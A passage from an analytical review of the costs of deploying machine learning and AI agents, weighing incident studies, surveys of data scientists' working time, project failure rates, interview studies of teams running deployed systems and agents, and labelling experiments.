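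The ordinary causes included faulty scheduling software, overloaded servers and new versions that engineers had not checked properly. The lecture notes also list data from several sources joined incorrectly. A bad join is an ordinary software mistake, but in a machine learning pipeline it produces bad training data, and the Stanford group would probably have counted the repair as data preparation. The count therefore depends on how one classifies such cases. The review is good evidence that models are not the main cause of outages, but it doesn't show that machine learning products are as cheap to run as other software.

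A count also gives every outage the same weight, and the failures specific to machine learning may be the more expensive ones. In *ML Outage Fable*, Underwood (2021) warned that the quality of a model's outputs is hard to monitor, so the public is often first to notice a problem. In *SRE for ML*, Underwood said that once a model is stable, quality problems often have an ordinary cause, either a stalled pipeline or a wrong setting in the live system. Underwood considered it unresolved whether the model's developers or the operations engineers should handle these problems.

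The lecture notes predicted that ordinary software failures would become a smaller share of all failures as tools matured. Later records from services that run large language models show little sign of this decline, though they come from a different company and a new kind of product.

### Incidents in services that run language models

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's GPT models, between June 2020 and February 2024. Infrastructure problems, such as worn-out processors, caused 27.2% of the severe incidents, wrong settings 24.5%, bugs in code 21.5%, customers' incorrect use of the service 14.1% and operators' mistakes 12.7%.

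None of these categories is a weakness in the model itself. In 14.5% of the incidents the service appeared to run normally but returned invalid output, and even this sometimes had a mechanical cause, such as faulty processors that turned answers into gibberish. Mediocre answers from a working service don't usually lead to an incident report, so these records can't be used to estimate how much customers would gain from a better model.

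Incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services took 72% longer to resolve on average than incidents in its other cloud services. People, rather than automatic monitors, first reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% for the other services. Of the monitors' alarms, 11.0% were false, compared with 3.8% for the other services. Engineers had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of service. Some of these differences may reflect how new the products were, since 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview.

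Engineers rarely repaired the underlying fault first. They resolved only 7.6% of the severe incidents by changing code, although bugs had caused 21.5%. They resolved 15.2% by rolling back to an earlier version and 22.4% by improvised measures, such as limiting one customer's rate of requests. Any permanent repair came later, so the time to resolve an incident does not include all the work it caused.

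The 2025 study by Ranganathan and colleagues covers 156 severe incidents at Microsoft between April and June of that year. About 60% began in the inference engine, mostly because requests timed out or the engine ran out of resources. Infrastructure caused 20%, model configuration 16% and operational problems, such as badly set alerts, 4%. The configuration errors were mostly missing or wrong headers, the information sent with a request. Only about five of the 156 incidents were invalid outputs caused by a wrong configuration. These shares are approximate, because when an incident had several causes the study used whichever came first in its summary.

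Many of the timeouts were easy to fix. A long request could hit the time limit just before the engine finished the answer. Sending the answer in pieces as the engine produced it kept the connection open, and for one customer the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% to 0.47% between February and March 2025. Ranganathan and colleagues chose this customer as an example but report similar improvements for others.

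A better model doesn't necessarily reduce this kind of work and may increase it. Models that reason at length before answering take longer and use more computing, which makes timeouts and shortages more likely. Reasoning models were involved in 39 of the 156 incidents, but we can't tell whether they failed more often than other models without knowing their share of the traffic.

Incident response is still partly manual. Monitors caught 74% of these incidents before any customer reported them. In nearly half, engineers only had to watch the system recover, but that still took their time. Another 28% needed an urgent change to code or settings. Three-quarters of the incidents ended within 32 hours in April and within 49 hours in May. These figures are elapsed time, and the study does not count how many people worked on each incident or for how long.

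Companies that run open models on their own machines do this work themselves. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, traced 320 of them to the computing environment, mostly to incompatible software, and 181 to users' settings or how they called the software. Even when the model ran but did the wrong thing, the environment and settings were the most likely causes. A company that pays to use a hosted model avoids much of this work, though the provider presumably recovers the cost in its prices.

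Records of severe incidents are more likely to include failures that somebody notices quickly. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) summarises a study by Liu and colleagues of 929 bugs in five inference engines, in which more than 35% caused wrong outputs, hangs or other symptoms without a crash. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined only silent incidents like these, in a single system that runs language model agents. It found 22 between 9 April and 2 June 2026, or about one every two and a half days. In each incident, the system was failing for a period while every automatic indicator showed it as healthy.

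Investigating a silent failure takes a lot of work. Before making a fix, the engineers had to draw the full chain of causes and reconstruct the timeline, to the minute where the logs allowed. They also had to identify what set off the failure, what spread it and what hid it until a person noticed. The 22 incidents can't show what share of all failures is silent, because the study left out failures that set off an alarm. The count is also a minimum, since a silent failure is recorded only after somebody finds it.

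## Surveys of working time and project failure

Logs of computing and outages leave out most of the hours that people work, so the usual way to measure those hours is to ask people. Two well-known claims are that data scientists spend 80% of their time preparing data and that 87% of data science projects never reach production. Both would support the Stanford group's argument, but neither figure comes from a survey that measured it.

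### Where "80% of the time" came from

The figure predates the job title "data scientist". Around 2000, Jermyn, Dixon and Read, in *Preparing Clean Views of Data for Data Mining*, reported the conventional wisdom that preparation takes 60 to 80% of the time in data mining, the search for useful patterns in large datasets. They credited this to a 1997 conference paper by D. Romano on insurance and banking. Within a few pages, they went from writing that conventional wisdom "suggests" this to writing that practical experience "shows" it, though they had measured nothing in between. *Data Preparation for Data Mining*, a later overview, credits a similar range to SPSS, a company that sold statistics software.

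The earliest count with a known sample is a reader poll by the newsletter KDnuggets. Piatetsky-Shapiro (2003), in *Poll Results*, reported that 187 people estimated the share of project time they spent cleaning and preparing data. The median estimate was 65 to 70%, and a quarter of them chose the top bracket, above 80%. Voting was voluntary, and people who find this work irritating were probably more likely to vote.

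Lohr's *New York Times* article *For Big-Data Scientists, 'Janitor Work' Is Key Hurdle To Insights* (2014) brought to a wide public the estimate that data scientists spend 50 to 80% of their time collecting and preparing data. The article attributed the range to "interviews and expert estimates". Several of the people Lohr quoted ran start-ups that sold software for this work.

CrowdFlower, a company that sold data cleaning and labelling, then ran the survey that most people now cite. CrowdFlower questioned 80 data scientists, according to TechCentral.ie's *Data scientists bemoan status as mostly digital 'janitors'* (2016). In CrowdFlower's *2016 Data Scientist report* (2016), 60% said they spent the most time cleaning and organising data, 19% collecting data, 9% looking for patterns, 4% refining algorithms and 3% building training sets.

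These are shares of people, not of hours. If cleaning takes 30% of the week for the 60% who put it first and 10% for everyone else, it takes 22% of working time on average. The true average could also be far higher, and it can't be worked out from the answers to this question.

Gil Press, writing in *Forbes*, read CrowdFlower's chart as a division of the working day. Guess, on Dataversity, quoted Press's summary that data scientists spend 60% of their time on cleaning data and 19% on collecting it, and so around 80% on the two together. ADTmag's *Data Scientists Love Jobs, Dislike What They Do Most* (2016) correctly kept the 60% as a share of respondents, but wrote that they spent "most of their time" on cleaning, which means more than half. CrowdFlower had reported only that they spent more time on cleaning than on anything else. Its report also quoted the *New York Times* figure of up to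 80%, so readers could easily think that one number confirmed the other.

Another survey was probably misreported in a similar way. BigDATAwire (2015) reported that 30% of business intelligence staff, who prepare reports from company data, spent 50 to 90% of their time cleaning it. Xplenty, which sold a data preparation service, paid for the survey. Another news site reported that such staff spent 50 to 90% of their time preparing data. It was probably describing the same survey but left out the 30%, which made a minority's workload look typical of all staff.

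CrowdFlower's later surveys were less dramatic. In 2017, 51% of 179 data scientists said that collecting, labelling, cleaning and organising data took up most of their time, a lower share than in 2016 even though the list of tasks was longer. TDWI's *How Do Data Scientists Really Feel about Their Work* (2017) reported from the same survey that data scientists spent 53% of their time on tasks they disliked. In 2019, when the company was called Figure Eight, 73.5% of its technical respondents said they spent at least a quarter of their time managing, cleaning or labelling data.

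### Surveys that asked for shares of time

It is better to ask people to divide their time among a list of tasks. Munson (2011), in *A Study on the Importance of and Time Spent on Different Modeling Steps*, asked people to choose one system they had worked on and divide the whole team's effort among six steps, excluding computer running time. The median shares were 20% for collecting data, 20% for preparing it and 14% for building the model. Munson recruited these volunteers through mailing lists, an online forum and word of mouth, and warned that nobody could know how representative they were.

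Anaconda, which distributes data science software, asked much larger groups a similar question. It recruited respondents largely through social media and its own email list, and offered a prize draw. The table compares its results with Munson's and with those of an earlier survey by the consultancy Rexer Analytics, which Munson reprinted.

| Survey | Answers | Collecting and preparing data | Choosing and training models | Deployment |
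|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rexer Analytics | 265 | 36% | 20% | 9% |
| Munson, 2011 | 57 | 20% + 20% | 14% | Not listed |
| Anaconda's *2020 State of Data Science* (2020) | 1,099 | 45% | 23% | 11% |
| Anaconda's *2021 State of Data Science* (2021) | 2,030 | 39% | 24% | 11% |
| Anaconda's *2022 State of Data Science* (2022) | 1,966 | 38% | 26%, including deployment | |

A 2018 survey by Kaggle, a website that hosts modelling competitions, found a lower share of time spent on data work. Users reported spending about 11% of a typical project gathering data and 15% cleaning it. They may do less of this work than others because Kaggle's competitions usually supply the data ready-made.

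In all of these surveys, people reported spending more time on data than on models, which supports the Stanford group's claim that most of the effort lies outside modelling. But data work took between about a quarter and a half of their time, well short of 80%. A tool that halved data work would save 40% of all working time if data work took 80% of it, but only 19% if it took 38%. In *Cost of Data Wrangling*, a message to a mailing list on research data, Johnson (2020) called the 80% figure "a bit of an urban myth" but thought it unimportant whether the truth was 80% or 60%, because the problem was massive either way. That is a fair reason to work on data quality, but estimating how much time the work would save requires a more accurate figure.

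The fall in Anaconda's figures from 45% to 38% is weak evidence that tools improved. In 2021 Anaconda added reporting and presentation to the list of tasks, and respondents gave it 17% of their time, which must have lowered the shares of other tasks even if nobody's working week had changed. The 2021 averages also add up to 106%. Scaled to 100%, the data share that year was about 37%, so it hardly changed between 2021 and 2022.

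The lists of tasks also limit what these surveys can show about deployment and monitoring. Anaconda's survey had no category for monitoring a model in use. Some of Munson's respondents complained that the six steps left out fitting the model into a larger system and turning a prototype into robust software, two of the jobs the Stanford group called productionization. People also report their own time inaccurately. Nine of Munson's 57 respondents gave percentages that did not add up to 100, including one whose total was 27.

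Newer figures are scarce and cover somewhat different jobs. In JetBrains' 2023 survey, *Data Science*, nearly half of respondents spent at least 30% of their time preparing data. *2025 State of Data Analysts in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that analysts in the United Kingdom spend 11.29 hours a week collecting and preparing data, about 28% of a 40-hour week and the most of any country surveyed. Most analysts write reports rather than build machine learning products, so the figure is only a rough guide. Anaconda surveyed 211 practitioners for its *State of Data Science & AI Report* (2025) but published no breakdown of working time.

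### Whether long hours mean missing tools

In CrowdFlower's 2016 survey, only 14% of the data scientists felt that their tools were holding them back. When asked what support they lacked, 27% wanted more direction from management and about a quarter wanted a larger team. These answers count mildly against the idea that data work is slow because good tools are missing, but people may not miss a tool they have never seen. By contrast, Michael Cavaretta, a data scientist at Ford, told Lohr that the field needed better tools.

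Some data preparation time goes on decisions that a tool can't make. Jermyn and colleagues describe a mailing list of business school graduates that served several purposes. A record with a name and a country was enough to estimate how international a school was, but useless for posting a questionnaire. Software can apply either standard in seconds once somebody has chosen it. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist, told Lohr that the purpose often changes as people learn from the data, so they have to prepare it again. Surveys count these hours as data preparation, but they are part of working out what the product should do.

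### What Microsoft's engineers found difficult

Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019) surveyed a better-defined group for *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, and they were not selling a cleaning service. They first interviewed 14 people at Microsoft, mostly senior leaders, starting with teams known for mature use of machine learning and then following recommendations. They used the interviews to write a questionnaire and sent it to 4,195 members of internal mailing lists on AI. Of the 551 people who replied (about 13%), some 42% worked in data and applied science and 32% in software engineering.

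Respondents described the challenges they and their teams faced in answer to an open question, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. The researchers also divided 308 respondents into three groups of equal size by years of personal experience with AI and compared the groups. The table ranks the challenges within each group by how often people raised them.

| Challenge | Least experienced | Middle | Most experienced |
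|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, collecting, cleaning and managing data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Education and training | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Support for the whole pipeline | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fitting AI into larger systems | 5 | 16 | 13 |
| AI tools | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Scale | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Changing, evaluating and deploying models | 15 | 6 | 4 |

Data is the top problem at every level of experience, and the most experienced people raised it 60% more often than the least experienced. Problems with tools, scale and deployment also came up much more often as experience increased, which fits the Stanford group's account of engineers who can train a model but lack good tools for the rest of the work.

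However, the comparison does not follow the same engineers over time. Amershi and colleagues think that experienced engineers probably get harder assignments, which would make tools and scale more prominent even if experience itself had no effect. "Changing, evaluating and deploying models" also combines work on the model with work around it, so its rise is hard to attribute to either.

The ranking comes from the open question, so it measures how readily a problem comes to mind rather than how much time it takes. A team could spend most of its hours on routine evaluation and still name data first because data problems are unpredictable. The questionnaire, which Microsoft Research published as *Software Engineering and AI*, also asked for weekly hours on nine stages, from deciding what a model should do to monitoring it in use. Unlike Anaconda's questionnaire, it listed labelling and monitoring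 separately.

Some of the difficulty was organisational. To collect a new value from a product's diagnostic feed, engineers had to wait for other teams to update and release the product, and then for fresh data to arrive. A more flexible data-collection system might shorten that wait, but a better data-cleaning program would not.

### The 87%, the 53% and the 95%

Surveys of working time mostly reach people whose projects are under way, and failure rates are meant to account for the other projects. The best-known rate, that 87% of data science projects never make it into production, comes from the headline of a July 2019 article on the technology news site VentureBeat. The article reported a panel discussion at VentureBeat's own conference, with speakers from IBM and the clothing company Gap. It gave no sample, no definition of a project and no period within which a project had to succeed,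 so the figure may be right for some group of companies, but there is no way to know which.

The research firm Gartner reported in 2020 that only 53% of projects make it from prototype to production. The 53% is sometimes misquoted as the failure rate, which is 47%. A later Gartner survey, of 644 people in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom in late 2023, put the share reaching production at 48%. Gartner's respondents were estimating an average for their organisations, and few companies keep a register of abandoned prototypes. In the 2023 survey, 49% of respondents named the difficulty of estimating and demonstrating a project's value as the main obstacle.

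The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It draws on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses from senior leaders at conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. According to its summary, 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. News coverage reported this as 95% of pilots failing.

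The report's detailed figures are less bleak. They show that 60% of organisations had evaluated a custom or task-specific tool, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production, which is a quarter of those that ran a pilot. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 80% had investigated them, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had put them into use, which is four-fifths of those that ran a pilot. The 95% therefore includes the many organisations that never piloted a custom tool.

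Critics also objected to the definition of success. The group counted a custom tool as successful if users or executives had mentioned a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved each clerk an hour a week might go unmentioned, while an enthusiastic manager could report such an effect without evidence. Others pointed out that Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, and that the report recommended similar systems. The report attributed most failures to tools that did not remember feedback or adapt to how people worked, rather than to a lack of staff or infrastructure. Those shortcomings were due partly to product design and partly to the limits of models in early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

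### Why a failure rate does not reveal a cause

A project can stop because the model is too inaccurate, the data never arrive, nobody will pay to run it or the idea was poor. Gartner's 47% combines all these cases. It therefore doesn't show whether most of the projects stopped because of inaccurate models, which better models would remedy, or because they lacked deployment software, as the Stanford group argues.

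The failure rate also depends on whether one counts models or pipelines. In the Google logs that Xin and colleagues analysed, most trained models never reached production, but every pipeline had deployed at least one model.

Better tools can raise the failure rate. Suppose a carpet mill can afford two prototypes a year and puts one into use, so half its projects fail. If new software makes prototypes cheap enough for the mill to try ten and keep three, the failure rate rises to 70%, but the mill has three working products instead of one. Something like this has probably happened with language models, which let a team build a plausible demonstration in an afternoon.

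Surveys of successful teams, such as Pan and colleagues' survey of people who run deployed agents, don't have to define failure, but they can't show what stopped other teams from succeeding.

### Barriers that firms report

In Anaconda's 2025 survey, more than 57% of respondents said it took over a month to move a project from development to production. The challenges they named most often were poor communication between teams, the cost of computing, security and regulation, and data quality. Only 16% named drift and other decline in a model over time, and 15% named checking for false or poor outputs. Anaconda suggested that both would matter more as companies built smaller models of their own. The low figures may mean that many respondents had not yet run a product long enough to see it decline.

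Government statistical offices have no product to sell, and they survey proper samples of firms, including many that have never tried AI. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a sample of about 1.2 million firms on business conditions. When it added questions about AI in the winter of 2023–24, firms with no plans to use AI most often said that it did not apply to their business. Far fewer cited cost, data or skills. A small roofing company that gives this answer may have judged sensibly, or it may not have looked into AI at all.

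Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Firms that had considered AI but did not use it most often blamed a lack of expertise. This probably differs from the American result largely because Eurostat asked about obstacles at firms that had already considered AI, most of which no longer thought it irrelevant.

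Survey answers citing a lack of expertise fit both the Stanford group's argument and the rival one. The Stanford group wanted tools that would let people build products without a team of specialists, but a ready-made model that follows written instructions also spares a firm from hiring specialists. A firm that ticks "lack of expertise" on a form does not specify which kind of help it needs.

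## Interviews with teams that run deployed systems

An interviewer can ask about things a survey form can't, such as what went wrong on a particular project and who had to fix it. But the samples are small, and researchers recruit most participants through their own contacts. Interviews are therefore better evidence of how work builds up around a model than of how common each problem is.

### Data problems that surface late

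For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for fields such as health care, farming and wildlife protection. Twenty-three worked in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The researchers were looking for what they called data cascades, in which an early problem with data causes damage much later. Of the people interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45% had experienced two or more on a project.

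The most common kind of failure, which 55% of interviewees reported, began when a model trained on clean data was used in the physical world. Models that detected eye disease failed when specks of dust appeared on the images. Traffic cameras moved slightly in bad weather, and the models stopped detecting violations. These failures took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always came after deployment.

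Of the people interviewed, 43% described cascades of problems that began when engineers made decisions that needed expertise they lacked. Patrollers disputed one Indian team's predictions of where poachers would strike, and most past attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Conflicting incentives were blamed by 32%. A health worker who collected data for an Indian start-up stopped trying because the pay was 3,000 rupees a month however good the data were. Poor documentation affected 21%, including a robotics team that lost four months of medical data after collaborators changed the format.

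The 92% figure doesn't show that data problems cost more than modelling problems. The interviews were about data quality, and anyone who talks about that for 75 minutes will probably remember a bad experience. The interview topics didn't include an equivalent list of modelling failures. Data work was also unusually hard in these projects, since 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch.

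Better tools would prevent only some of these failures. Software can warn a team that a camera has moved, and one researcher in India found that data quality rose when field workers could see quality indicators as they worked. But software can't raise a health worker's pay or make a patroller available for a meeting. Better modelling can also help, and a few teams trained on blurred or altered images so that their models would work on poor ones.

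*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) reviewed published accounts of deployments, without interviewing anyone, and found a similar mixture of problems at every stage, from collecting data to updating a live model. The developers of Firebird, which helps Atlanta's fire department choose buildings to inspect, had to combine 12 datasets in which the same addresses were written differently, and spent a lot of time correcting them.

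Airbnb's search team began with a neural network so complex that several attempts to deploy it failed. The team succeeded only after cutting it down to a single hidden layer of 32 units. After deploying 150 models, Booking.com found that a more accurate model often brought no extra business, partly because clicks were a poor guide to bookings.

Paleyes and colleagues did not rank the problems by severity, because severity depends on the business and the team. Their review shows that problems occur at every stage, but not which stage costs the most. It also leaves out projects that nobody wrote about.

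### Depending on other teams

Much of the delay in these projects comes from waiting for other people. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 45 people at 28 organisations, most of them outside the largest technology companies. Training data was the most common source of friction. In almost every project, the data scientists were unhappy with the amount or quality of the data they received. One got a spreadsheet with only 50 rows, and would have liked a week or two with somebody who understood the data. Another could not get data from the company's data warehouse team because it was hard to show what the project would add to profits.

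Teams that hired their own data collectors were noticeably more satisfied, which suggests that part of the problem is bargaining power. But hiring also caused difficulties. One team gave several labelling companies the same unclear specification, and the companies disagreed widely about the labels as a result.

These accounts come mostly from one side. About half of the 45 people interviewed worked in machine learning roles, and the group included few managers, no clients and no dedicated data specialists. The warehouse team may have had good reasons to put other work first.

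The order of work also caused problems. Half of the organisations (14) built a model first and a product around it later. One customer of such a team liked the predictions but not how the system looked or worked. Another 12 started from a product and then asked for a model, which could lead to impossible promises. At one company, a project manager wanted to claim that the product would have no false positives.

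Nineteen of the 45 people said that the uncertainty of machine learning made it hard to estimate how long a project would take. When time ran out, some teams released a weaker model, and others postponed or cancelled the release. This uncertainty is a modelling expense, because nobody can predict how long it will take to reach an accuracy not yet reached on the same data. A good ready-made model shortens the experiment, but better deployment software does not.

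### Testing and watching models in use

Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how their products behaved in use. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers in 2021 and 2022, in areas such as advertising, banking and self-driving cars. These engineers were a more experienced group, because each looked after a model in production.

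These engineers kept updating their test sets. Ten described adding failures from live use, so that the next version could not repeat them unnoticed. At one small company, every failed prediction went into a queue that three people worked through once a week, and analysts then collected similar examples. Companies with riskier products, such as self-driving cars, had separate teams for this work.

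An advertising manager at a large company said that trying one new input to a model took more than three months. About 40 to 50% of new ideas reached a first launch, and the company then dropped about half of those, sometimes for legal or privacy reasons, leaving roughly one idea in four or five.

The cost of checking a model depends heavily on how soon engineers learn the right answer. Engineers who worked on recommendations knew almost at once, because the user either clicked or didn't. An engineer in finance waited at least two weeks and sometimes never found out. One company spent two to three years building a process for people to label live data.

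When engineers can't quickly check whether a model's predictions were correct, they often monitor the incoming data instead, and this produces too many alarms. Suppose a model has 200 input columns, each with its own alarm, and each alarm goes off wrongly on 1% of days. If the alarms are independent, at least one will go off on 87% of days, since 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and could recall only one that had required getting up at night. Most of the engineers worried less about slow drift than about missing or corrupted data, because they retrained often. None had a scientific method for choosing how often to retrain. One started the next training run when the last one finished, every three to four hours.

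Better tools would help here. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later interview study, lists visibility as one of three themes of successful practice, because engineers who can find the source of a bug quickly can fix it faster. But general tools do not always fit. In one case reviewed by Paleyes and colleagues, developers building a system for two American police departments needed ordinary-sounding checks on data and performance, but had to write them all from scratch to suit the problem.

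Some of the engineers reduced maintenance by changing the models. A manager at a self-driving car company described replacing many small models with fewer, bigger neural networks, which removed "entire classes of bugs" that arose where one model depended on another. An engineer in marketing trained three classifiers on a shared network instead of a separate model for each of hundreds of products. Pinterest merged three separately maintained image representations, which simplified deployment and improved the results on each task.

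The engineers also built rules around weak models. One team's chatbot for businesses might tell a customer that a shop opened at 9 a.m. without knowing its hours, so the team blocked any suggested reply that contained a time. They found filters like this more effective than retraining the model to give the right answer. Although the filters count as work outside the model, the team needed them only because the model made things up.

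### Teams that run AI agents

The same question matters more for agents, because an agent can take many steps before anyone sees a mistake. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026, first released in December 2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied how organisations build and run agents. Zaharia, who co-wrote the 2017 Stanford paper, co-led the project.

Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users, 14 in full production and six in pilots. The agents did work such as processing insurance claims, answering employees' questions and diagnosing server failures. The researchers also ran an online survey that drew 306 responses, 86 of which described agents in production or pilots. The table gives the main results and the number of people or teams behind each.

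| Finding | Evidence | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used ready-made models without further training | Interviews | 70% | 14 of 20 |
| Worked without an evaluation set | Interviews | 75% | 15 of 20 |
| Relied on people to check outputs | Survey | 74% | 23 of 31 |
| Agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in | Survey | 68% | 41 of 60 |
| Ranked core technical performance as the top challenge | Survey | 38% | 11 of 29 |

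The survey has few answers per question because every question was optional and many people skipped some. Even with a random sample of 29, a result of 38% would be compatible with a true share from about 23% to 56%. The researchers recruited people at an agent conference and a meetup, and through an online course and professional networks, so the sample was not random. "Core technical performance" is also a broad category, which covers speed, scale and computing limits as well as reliability. Pan and colleagues describe the results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates.

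Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams kept their agents under control by giving them a fixed structure. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It works on its own within each stage but can't change the order. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, so an agent could diagnose a server failure and propose a repair, but an engineer had to carry it out. In the survey, 52% of deployed agents mainly served the organisation's own employees. Mistakes in internal use do less harm, and somebody is on hand to catch them.

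Most of the interviewed teams avoided training a model further because this took a lot of effort and they would have to repeat it whenever the provider changed the model. They wrote instructions for a ready-made model instead, and most wrote their own code around it rather than use a framework. Seventeen of the 20 used closed commercial models. They considered the running costs negligible compared with the pay of the nurses and engineers whose time the agents saved.

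### The cost of checking

A team that doesn't train its own model doesn't need training labels, but it still needs known good answers for an evaluation set. Of the five teams that had built one, four drew on existing material such as logs and support tickets, and one had experts label examples from scratch. Two of the interviewed teams reported spending months collecting and labelling data. A team whose product differs from client to client might need a new evaluation set for each one. Part of the labelling cost that the Stanford group described has therefore moved from training to testing.

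The other 15 teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare the results of giving different users different versions. Coding agents are easier to check, because software can compile and test their code. The team behind the insurance agent might learn of a mistake only when it led to a financial loss or delayed a patient's approval.

Without quick automatic checks, people have to read the outputs. Among survey respondents, 52% also had a language model judge the outputs. All the interviewed teams that did this also had people review some outputs. The model gave each answer a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the others.

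Pan and colleagues did not measure how many hours this took, but a simple calculation shows why it matters. Let *t* be the time a task takes by hand, *v* the time to check the agent's answer and *e* the share of answers that are wrong. If the checker finds every error and redoes those tasks by hand, each task takes *v* + *et* of human time on average. If a task takes 60 minutes by hand, checking takes 10 and a fifth of the answers are wrong, the average is 22 minutes, a saving of almost two-thirds. A better model that halves the errors saves six more minutes, and a better tool that halves the checking time saves five. Even with a perfect model, people would spend 10 minutes checking each answer until they had enough evidence to skip the check.

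A team can safely skip checking some answers only if it knows which ones are likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 16 agent systems allowed this. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data labelling and evaluation. They used 750 medical record audits, with questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence, and a rule decided which verdicts went to a clinician. The researchers picked the cheapest rule that met an accuracy target, then tested it on held-back cases.

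Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% for the one using GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for the one using Sonnet 5. To meet a target of 76%, the first needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its audits and the second only 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand audits. This is probably because the second system's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. The gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere, since this is one task with a modest target, but it shows that systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of checking.

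### System design or a better model

Pan and colleagues concluded that teams make agents reliable through the design of the whole system rather than through advances in models or algorithms. The Stanford group had argued something similar eight years earlier. The rival view is that agents are unreliable because the models are not good enough, and that step limits, read-only access and human approval are workarounds. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) took this view in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, writing that current constraints on agents "reflect genuine capability limitations". They work at Surge AI, which sells data for training and testing models.

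The practices that the interviewed teams described fit both the view that the expense comes from the system around the model and the view that it comes from the model's errors. For example, a carpet mill that has an inspector recheck every roll its detector flags has a well-designed system, but it needs the inspector because the detector makes mistakes.

The reliability problems that teams reported in the interviews also don't establish whether model quality or the work around the model matters more. At least seven teams had incomplete tests, which a better model would not fix directly. At least five had errors that grew as tasks became more complex, which a better model probably would reduce. At least five had trouble with old software and with existing security or compliance rules, where a better model would help less.

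The teams had also already done much of what the rival interpretation implies they should. They tried the most powerful models available to them and chose the ones that worked best, so their design work built on that choice. The study does not include teams that gave up because no model was good enough.

Two findings do favour system design. New versions of a model sometimes broke working agents, because the agents' instructions and tests were fitted to the old version's behaviour. Some teams therefore ran old and new models side by side. The only team that let its agent explore freely did so in a sandbox, a copy of the system cut off from live use, where automatic tests checked the agent's code. That team could choose from the same generation of models as the others, so the ease of checking code probably explains much of the agent's freedom, though models are also especially good at writing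 code, which may explain some of it.

Ritchie and colleagues isolated the effect of the model by giving each one the same instructions, tools and 150 customer service tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks, and the top three models led the next group by more than 10 percentage points. The weaker models often misused the tools, while the stronger ones failed mostly because they missed an obvious inference. These models are about a year old, so the failure rates are out of date, but the differences between models on an identical system still support the rival reading that model quality matters.

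Changing the system may also fix a failure that a better model avoids. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from Vortex Labs, which the shop's database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models searched with the space, found nothing and reported that the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as odd and searched another way. A search tool that ignored spaces would have prevented all three failures, but the experiment kept the tools fixed.

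A better test would run the same tasks with an older and a newer model, each in both a simple system and a carefully engineered one with fixed stages, better tools and automatic checks. The invented numbers below are failures per 100 tasks under each interpretation.

| Model and system | If good design is needed with any model | If design makes up for a weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, simple system | 40 | 40 |
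| Older model, engineered system | 10 | 10 |
| Newer model, simple system | 35 | 8 |
| Newer model, engineered system | 8 | 7 |

Engineering helps the older model by the same amount under both readings, so interviews with teams that have already engineered their systems can't show which reading is right. Researchers would need to test the newer model in the simple system to tell them apart. They would also need to count the minutes people spend checking, since a low failure count can be the result of somebody catching every failure.

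Another test would be to return to the same 20 teams and see what they changed after moving to stronger models. If they raised the step limits and dropped approvals without rebuilding anything else, the limits were compensating for the models' weaknesses. Pan and colleagues found that agents across all stages of development, including prototypes and research projects, took more steps than deployed ones, but these were different systems, so the comparison doesn't show whether limits loosen as models improve. Models have improved so much since the interviews that repeating them would now be a strong test.

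Pan and colleagues suspect that teams will deliberately keep humans involved. This is plausible where a person is accountable for the result. A nurse who has to answer for an insurance request has a reason to read it before it goes out, even if the agent is rarely wrong.

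## Experiments on cheaper ways to label data

Teams that run deployed systems often change their tools, models and staff together, so interviews with them can't separate the effects of each change. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. They have run many such experiments on labelling, one of the costs that the Stanford group wanted to reduce with better tools.

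### Why hand labelling is slow

Even easy labels take a long time to collect because models need so many. In *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), people paid online to judge whether a sentence described two people as married took 10 seconds per label on average. The largest hand-labelled training set in *Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018), a study at Google, had 175,000 examples. At 10 seconds each, one person would need 486 hours, or about 12 working weeks, to label them all.

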